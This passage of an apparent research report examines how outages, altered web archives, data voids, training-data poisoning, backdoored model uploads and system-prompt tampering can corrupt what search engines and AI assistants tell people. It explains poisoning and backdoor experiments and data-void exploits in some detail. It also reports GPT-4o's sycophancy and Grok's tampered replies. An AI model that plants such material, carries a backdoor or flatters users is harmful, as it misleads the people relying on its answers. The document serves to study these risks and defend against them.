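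The address record was now empty, and none of the three enactors could fix it, so staff had to repair it by hand. Having three enactors was good protection against a fire or power cut at one site, but it also made this fault possible, because one enactor could overwrite another's work.

Staff restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another twelve hours. A system that manages Amazon's physical servers had built up so much work that tasks expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue. Later, working equipment failed automatic health checks, and Amazon's software took some of it out of service. Engineers had to switch off the automatic failover to get the capacity back.

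Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although updates between them and Virginia lagged. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because the software checked their permissions in Virginia. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, said of a shorter Microsoft outage in April 2026 that how far a failure reaches depends on what relies on the faulty part, wherever that part is.

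Cloudflare's failure of 18 November 2025 spread to its servers around the world through a single file. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each website visitor is to be a bot, and every few minutes it sends an updated settings file for that model to all its machines. A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The software could handle at most 200 entries, far more than the 60 or so it normally used. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours, according to Cloudflare (2025).

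In February 2026 another Cloudflare failure affected customers who own blocks of internet addresses and rely on Cloudflare to tell other networks where to find them. An automated job meant to remove unused blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block, and it withdrew about 1,100, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. The disruption lasted six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Some of the people affected might not have known that Cloudflare was involved, which would have made the problem harder to diagnose.

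Physical events can also disable several backups at once. In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight fires did more damage. Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres. A business with one copy of its data in each country would have been well protected against a local power cut, but the war damaged data centres in both countries.

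The Google failure in London in October 2026 was more local. A fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of three groups of data centres in the region. A misconfigured controller there delayed the return of power, and the disruption lasted about six hours. It affected Royal Mail, HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Revolut, among others.

The last column of the table below is an inference from how each failure spread, since the companies did not test these alternatives.

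| Outage | What the failed parts shared | Protection that fell short | What would probably have kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2026 | A defective Windows fix | Spare servers and regional barriers | Another company's email service |
| Amazon, October 2025 | One address record | Three separate enactors | A copy in another region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | One settings file | Servers around the world | A second delivery network |
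| Cloudflare, February 2026 | One cleanup job | Limits on what the job could remove | Addresses announced by another network |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Exposure to one war | Several data centres in the Gulf | A copy outside the Gulf |
| Google, October 2026 | One site's power system | The controller for the power supply | A copy elsewhere in London |

All but the London failure had a common cause that is not covered by the usual protections of spare machines or a copy at a nearby site. The London failure was closer to the kind of accident a nearby copy is meant for, though a customer would have had to set one up beforehand.

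### When the data does not come back

The main loss in all these outages was time, but a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 did permanent damage. The fire began in lithium-ion batteries and led to the shutdown of more than 600 government systems. It also destroyed G-Drive, an online system where civil servants stored their working files. G-Drive held 858 terabytes of data and had no off-site backup. Officials said it was too large to back up. Some finished documents survived in other government systems, but drafts and working papers that existed only on G-Drive were lost.

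UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, came close to a similar loss in May 2024. When Google staff set up a private cloud for the fund a year earlier, they left one setting blank. The software defaulted to a one-year term and deleted everything in that private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper had paid for duplicates in two locations, but the deletion removed both. Members could not log in to their accounts for about a week.

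UniSuper recovered partly because it kept backups with another provider. It also had backups in a separate Google storage service, and the command that deleted its other copies could not reach either set.

The South Korean government could have protected its data from the fire by keeping a copy in almost any other building. UniSuper already had copies in separate locations, but it needed one that the same command could not delete. Keeping copies under separate control matters more against an attacker, because someone who takes over an administrator's account can delete or alter every copy that the account controls, however far apart the buildings are.

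In the UniSuper deletion, Amazon's 2025 outage and Cloudflare's February 2026 failure, software treated a blank or empty value as valid, with drastic effects. Requiring confirmation before removing everything would probably have prevented or limited the damage, and would also make such damage harder to cause on purpose.

### Web archives

A web archive can show what a page used to say, but only if it has a dated copy that nobody has altered.

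The best-known web archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit. In October 2024 intruders stole details of about 31 million user accounts. Visitors saw a message announcing the breach, and a flood of junk traffic helped force the archive offline. The Wayback Machine came back several days later, but at first it could not save new pages.

No evidence has emerged that the intruders changed any saved pages, and Brewster Kahle, the archive's founder, said the stored data was safe. Still, someone was able to display their own message to visitors. That falls far short of rewriting old captures, but it shows that a break-in at an archive can affect what people see there as well as its users' passwords.

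Archives also increasingly have gaps. The New York Times has blocked the Internet Archive's crawler, and The Guardian and Reddit have restricted what the archive can collect or show, partly because they worry that AI companies could use it to obtain material that the publishers do not let them take directly. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but the restrictions leave fewer independent records. If a newspaper later rewrote an article without saying so, outsiders might have no earlier version to compare it with. The Wayback Machine would appear to be working normally, and only someone looking for that page would find it missing.

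Archive.today, a separate service with an anonymous operator, is the clearest case of altered records. People often use it to read and save articles behind paywalls, and Wikipedia editors had used it widely to preserve the sources cited in its articles. In early 2026 the operator was in a dispute with a blogger who had written about the site. Wikipedia editors found that some snapshots had changed and now contained the blogger's name, which had not been on the original pages. They also concluded that the site had been directing traffic at the blogger's website to overload it.

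In February 2026, English-language Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using archive.today and to remove the almost 700,000 existing links to it. There is no evidence that more than a few snapshots had been altered. But readers could not tell from a snapshot alone whether it had been altered, so finding a few altered ones cast doubt on the rest.

Removing the links to archive.today also means that readers can no longer follow a link to check a source if the site held the only surviving copy of the page. Other archives may have copies of some pages, and library preservation networks guard against such losses by comparing copies held at many institutions, but neither can recover a page that nobody else saved.

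### What accidents reveal about deliberate corruption

Accidents are good evidence of how far a change can spread. Cloudflare's faulty file reached machines across its whole network within minutes, because the company needs to react quickly to new kinds of bot. Anyone who gained control of that process could presumably send out a harmful file just as fast. But the file contained settings for detecting bots, not the text of web pages, so the failure does not prove that someone could use the same route to alter a medical page.

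The cascade at Microsoft is weaker evidence. Servers failed one after another because each failure increased the load on the others. A page with the wrong dose adds no load, and it spreads only as fast as other services copy it.

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption also has less to do than one who must keep a service running and avoid discovery. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that disruption by AI is enough to make people lose control of things they care about, even if no AI system gains control of those things. An outage like Microsoft's would fit that description if an AI system had caused it.

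One part of Cloudflare's failure in November 2025 came closer to corruption than the rest of it did. Websites on an older version of its software kept running without showing errors, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. Some might have noticed a drop in visitors, but the software gave them no error message to explain it.

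During Amazon's outage, the company's customer support site moved to another region as planned. AWS had also designed the site to bypass a system that holds account information if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid information, which the backup plan did not cover, and the support site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

Even obvious failures can be hard to explain. An automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem three minutes after customers began to see errors, but engineers needed almost three more hours to identify the bad file and stop it from spreading. Staff suspected an attack, because the faults came and went at first and Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time. In fact, the faults were intermittent because some versions of the file were good and others bad, and the status page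 outage was a coincidence. An organisation may also mistake an attack for a bug, especially if it finds only a few wrong entries in a database.

Nearly all of the failures described here were immediately visible, and most were accidents. Quiet, deliberate corruption is not necessarily rare, because lists of major outages, such as Haranas's, can include only failures that somebody noticed. The changes at archive.today came to light during a public quarrel, when editors had a reason to examine the site closely. A similar change to an obscure page, by someone with no known grudge, would have been much more likely to go unnoticed.

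## How can planted material reach search results, AI answers and new models?

Changing a page on GOV.UK or a snapshot in an archive requires control of the site. Misleading an AI assistant can take much less access, because search companies and AI developers collect text from almost anyone who publishes it.

Planted text can reach an answer through retrieval or training. In retrieval, an assistant finds the text when it looks up pages for a question. In training, a developer uses the text to adjust a new model's numerical parameters so that the model gets better at predicting it. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately places text where developers will train models on it.

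| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| When the text takes effect | Once a search index includes the page | When a developer releases a model trained on it, often months later |
| Whom it can reach | Users of assistants that find the page | Users of every product built on the model |
| What happens if the page disappears | Answers recover once indexes drop it | The model keeps what it learned |
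| Trace in the answer | Often a link to the page | Usually none |

### Questions that few reliable pages answer

A planted page about methotrexate would have to compete with correct advice from regulators and hospitals, while one about an obscure supplement would have no competition. Researchers call a subject with few or no reliable pages a data void.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks an assistant whether "Ulvexa", an invented supplement, is safe for a child. The assistant searches the web, finds only the seller's pages and writes a confident answer with citations. On an ordinary results page, the parent might have noticed that every link looked odd.

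Data voids form around invented names and breaking news, when people start searching before officials have released any facts. They also form around old terms that reliable publishers have stopped using, and around loaded questions that those publishers never address directly. Sometimes two political camps use different words for the same thing, so a search using one camp's words returns only that camp's pages.

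To test how easily someone could exploit such gaps, Guerra and colleagues built 56 data voids and published one page for each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted material turned up in 31% of the tests, and in nearly all of these the assistant both used it and linked to it. Only 26.8% of the answers that used the material included a warning, so roughly 22% of all tests produced an answer that used it without a warning.

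The success rate was 42.3% on sites that search engines could find fairly easily, but only about 8% on obscure new sites, assuming the researchers ran equal numbers of tests at each of their three levels of visibility. The user's tone mattered much less than the choice of website. The study was large enough to rule out that a sceptical tone halves the odds of success, which would have cut a 31% rate to about 18%, but not to rule out smaller benefits.

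These figures apply only to questions that contain the attacker's chosen words. A parent who asked which supplements are safe for children would probably never come across Ulvexa. The experiment is good evidence that a single page can shape the answer to a question few other pages address, but it did not test whether an attacker can get people to ask that question.

Even on busier subjects, an answer may rest on a short list of pages, like the ten Claude cited in Willison's test. The citations also don't always show where a statement came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

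### Tests of the Pravda network

The best-studied case of possible planting is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. This led the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, to suggest that the network's real audience was AI models.

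The debate about whether this works began with NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by a company that rates news sites. Its analysts asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. They asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and did neither in the rest. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

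Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran each chatbot in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% linked to Pravda sites, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

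Critics fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard also scored strictly, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat. But its published examples include plain questions. When its analysts asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact, though he never banned it.

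Alyukov and colleagues found that all 34 of the chatbots' links to the Pravda network came in response to narrow questions, such as ones about details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Three of their 13 questions concerned well-known claims that major news organisations had debunked, and none of these produced a link to the network. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites because they find little else, not because Russia has "groomed" the models.

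This is good evidence that the network had not changed what the models themselves had learned about the war. If it had, false claims should have appeared in answers to the broad questions too. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, on purpose or by chance. Guerra and colleagues have since shown that filling them on purpose works, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially.

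Researchers ran several larger or broader tests in 2026. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe software that wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

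NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. The think tank Demos examined claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, and about one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little mainstream coverage and got by far the worst results.

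| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, asked in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, ten of them narrow | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, asked in two ways | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk it clearly |
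| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 from 5 models | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects in data voids | 256 from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. Suppose assistants repeat false claims in 70% of answers about data voids and in 3% of other answers. If a share *v* of a test's questions falls in data voids, the overall rate is:

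*R* = 0.70*v* + 0.03(1 − *v*)

The rate is 9.7% if 10% of the questions fall in data voids and 36.5% if half do. The 3% rate for other questions is invented, and the tests used different models and scoring rules. Still, the same assistant could produce an alarming or a reassuring result depending on the mix of questions. The risk to the public depends on how often real users ask questions that fall in data voids, which AI companies have the records to measure.

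NPR also ran its questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison missing from most of these studies. It counted a search as a failure if all the relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. On these questions, chatbots left propaganda claims unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries at the top of search results did so more often.

The language of a question can strongly affect which sources an AI assistant cites. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. An assistant can cite a source to rebut it, so these are not rates of false answers. But they do mean that voters in the same country got their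 information from quite different sources. The rate did not rise as the election approached, so a late burst of planting is unlikely to explain the gap.

### How much poisoned training data is enough?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically alter the public web pages on which developers train their models. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set.

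Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make large models safer, because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, which makes it possible to compare the two assumptions:

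| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% of the data | Share of the data in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 154,800 | 0.00016% |

The researchers trained models of all four sizes from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. This is a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

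They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

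In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference there.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the models most people use. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and developers train them further to make them helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive this later stage. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened.

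They also leave open whether subtler behaviour needs more documents. There is reason to think false facts would. A false methotrexate dose would compete with every correct page on the subject, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it. The results therefore don't show that 250 web pages could change what a model tells patients about a common drug.

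Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), come closer to testing a subtler aim, which is to slant a model's answers. They gave an older open-weight model, Llama-2-13b, extra training on text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about China's politics. But the researchers trained it on these documents separately, after its main training, which probably had more effect than scattering them among billions of others would have.

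Text from state-coordinated media is already in AI training data. Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set, matched Chinese state-coordinated media. This was 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and the share reached 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. State media may be part of the reason, but other differences between Chinese and English writing could also contribute. A government can have this effect without targeting AI, simply by publishing propaganda for its own citizens.

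### Common Crawl and Wikipedia

Poisoned text can spread more widely if it enters a source that many developers share. The most important is Common Crawl, because independent developers build their training sets from it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, an open collection made from Common Crawl, and found 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries. These media include public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose governments control what they publish.

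Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose mainly because independent state media shrank, from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp shift in 2024 mainly to publishers who blocked web crawlers. They applied each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, but using the 2022 ratings produced a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

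Publishers who keep their work away from AI companies can unintentionally widen data voids. Smaller languages are especially exposed, because a few state outlets can supply much of the available text. State media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection, and controlled outlets published more than half of those state media pages.

Common Crawl's main safeguard is releasing its data in dated batches. A developer who learns about a poisoned page can look for it and remove it before training the next model. But Common Crawl does not check whether pages are true, so those who use its data have to do the filtering. FineWeb's creators filter for quality and remove duplicates, but a well-written false article could pass both checks. They also remove duplicates only within each batch, so a page that stays online can enter the training data several times. Removing duplicates across all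 batches would have cut the 118 million state-media articles to 58 million.

Wikipedia is also a shared source for both retrieval and training. Its safeguards are stronger because volunteers watch it. They can reverse an edit within minutes, lock a disputed article and ban an unreliable source, as they did with archive.today. Every article also keeps a public history of its changes. However, developers often train on saved copies of the site, and a copy saved between a bad edit and its correction will still contain the error.

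A false statement may last longer if it comes with a citation, which can make it look better supported to readers and editors. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles often linked to Pravda sites as sources. But because these links are public and searchable, editors can find and remove them all at once, which they cannot do with claims that a model has already learned.

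### Malicious files on model hubs

An attacker can also skip the training data and upload a finished model to a hub such as Hugging Face. Some model files can contain code that runs when a developer opens them and could steal passwords or damage other files. Hubs scan uploads for such code, and newer file formats that store only numbers largely prevent the problem.

Neither protection helps if the model's weights are the problem. Someone could take a popular open-weight model, fine-tune it to give false answers on one subject and upload it as an improved version. The altered model might behave normally in every test that leaves out that subject. Developers can check a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but a matching hash only confirms that they received what the publisher uploaded.

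The most damaging target might be a model that helps software find relevant passages but doesn't write text for readers, such as the heavily downloaded one in Friedman's snapshot. An altered version could lower certain pages in the results or remove them, in every product that used it, without changing the pages themselves. Existing users would be safe until they downloaded the new version.

The source of such a fault would be hard to find. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that developers build AI products from other companies' models, data and tools, often with little documentation. Different inputs can also lead a model to the same output, so a wrong answer may not show which supplier caused it.

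### Filtering and its limits

The most direct defence is to keep known propaganda out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda from its training data and believe they were the first to do so. They took particular care with subjects on which Russian law suppresses other views, because Russian web text on these subjects is likely to give only the state's position. But filtering by subject can also remove honest Russian writing.

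Blocking websites is simpler, but the blocked material can still reach AI answers through other sites. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. Copilot may not have stopped using the Pravda sites completely, since Alyukov and colleagues found it linking to them that April. NewsGuard adds that the network keeps opening new sites, and that most of its claims are also available from the outlets it copies.

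Giving a model sources from opposing sides can make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Li and colleagues asked four older models about 251 disputed territories and gave them state-media articles to read. The models' answers were more consistent across languages when the articles came from all the countries with a claim than when they came from one country. But those answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact.

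Filling data voids with reliable pages addresses the cause of the problem. It can also help with training, since researchers cited by NPR found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies could also warn assistants when a query has few good results. A warning would help with Ulvexa, because the assistant has no honest page to find.

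### What advanced AI changes

The clearest change so far is that AI has made text easier to produce. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026) reports that NewsGuard's list of websites that publish AI-written news with little human oversight grew from about 2,000 to more than 3,000 by March 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written material can be as effective as human writing in experiments on influence.

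AI's ability to produce text at low cost may matter less than it seems. The Pravda network published millions of articles a year mostly by copying. One person could write the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment in a few weeks, and Guerra and colleagues needed only one page for each data void. AI helps more by making each page different, so that duplicate filters miss it, and by writing in languages the attacker does not speak.

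AI could also help an attacker get people to ask questions that lead to the planted material. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already made the user curious, for example by praising Ulvexa in a forum for parents. Doing this at scale takes many accounts that seem to belong to different people, each with a believable history. That used to require a large staff, but AI agents could now do much of the work. OpenAI has blocked accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns. That case is evidence of AI-written posts, but not of agents running accounts by themselves.

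AI may make the most difference in finding neglected questions. Greene and Shapiro's software shows that a small team can already question AI models thousands of times and score the answers automatically. A propagandist could use similar software to find subjects on which assistants rely on one or two weak pages. Health agencies and news organisations could run the same search and publish reliable pages first, but they would have to cover far more subjects than the propagandist, who needs only a few that they missed.

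## How much could a corrupted search engine or AI model change what people believe?

A company that runs a search engine or AI assistant can change its answers to any question, for all its users at once, and so can an employee or intruder who reaches the right part of its systems. Someone who plants web pages can influence only the answers that draw on those pages. It is less clear how much changing the answers would change people's beliefs. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of hints.

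### What an operator can change

A search company could move the MHRA's methotrexate advice to the fifth page of results without changing the text on GOV.UK. People using an AI assistant that draws on the same index would not see the list of results, or the page's lower position in it.

An assistant's operator can also change its system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation. This is the easiest change to make, because the instructions are in plain English and take effect in the next conversation. Velez and colleagues needed only about 140 words of instructions to make a chatbot raise arguments about one policy in ordinary conversations.

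Changing the model itself takes longer but can affect more products. Developers usually finish a model's training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or software score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer who changes the scoring can change how the model tends to answer in every product built on it, including those whose makers write their own system prompts.

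The serving software sends each question to a computer running the model and turns the model's calculations into words. A fault there can also spoil answers, even when the model file and the system prompt are intact. Comparing the file's hash with the original would not reveal the fault.

### Who noticed when answers went wrong

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's statistics. xAI's explanation appears in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

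The change bypassed xAI's normal review, according to *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025). X users noticed the strange replies the same day and shared screenshots. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, but heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company did not explain how an unauthorised person gained such access. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

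In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that unintentionally made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported users' delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy, a mild case of misalignment, to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main scoring signal, which had kept flattery in check.

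The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and user feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

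Anthropic took much longer to find the faults in its serving software later that year. According to its status notice, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in all:

- A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August.
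- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted text as the models generated it.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

Users started complaining in August, but at first the problem looked like normal variation. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic opened a formal incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, and said users' detailed reports helped isolate the bugs.

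In spring 2026 users noticed a similar decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how much reasoning the model did by default before it answered. On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made the model forgetful. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no problem with that line, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

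Anthropic's staff and tests could not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The 26 March bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may therefore help companies catch such mistakes before release.

| Case | What changed | Who raised the alarm | Time until the fix |
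|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users of X | Several hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | About five days |
| Claude, August 2025 | Serving software | Users | About a month |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Default setting, stored reasoning and system prompt | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days |

Grok's users noticed quickly because the replies were absurd. Programmers could tell that Claude had become worse because they could see the quality of its work. A patient who reads the wrong methotrexate dose would not notice the error until they fell ill. Nobody designed the changes to Grok and Claude to escape notice, so deliberate corruption could easily last longer than a month.

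### How persuasive an AI model can be

AI models can be more persuasive than human experts when they discuss political questions with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

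The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the subjects and did about eight hours of paid preparation. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
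| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

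People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. If an operator altered a model to give false facts, it would therefore probably remain almost as convincing.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

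Most of the AI models' effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. An operator who wanted to influence a vote would do better to keep a change in place until polling day than to make it a year earlier.

AI can also influence people while it helps them write. Bengio and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI model. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of influence as understudied.

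In the best-known work on biased search rankings, published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked undecided voters to research candidates on a mock search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate higher. They found that voters moved towards that candidate.

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure people encountered the biased material. In ordinary use, an operator who wants to change opinions has to wait until someone starts a suitable conversation or search.

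### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

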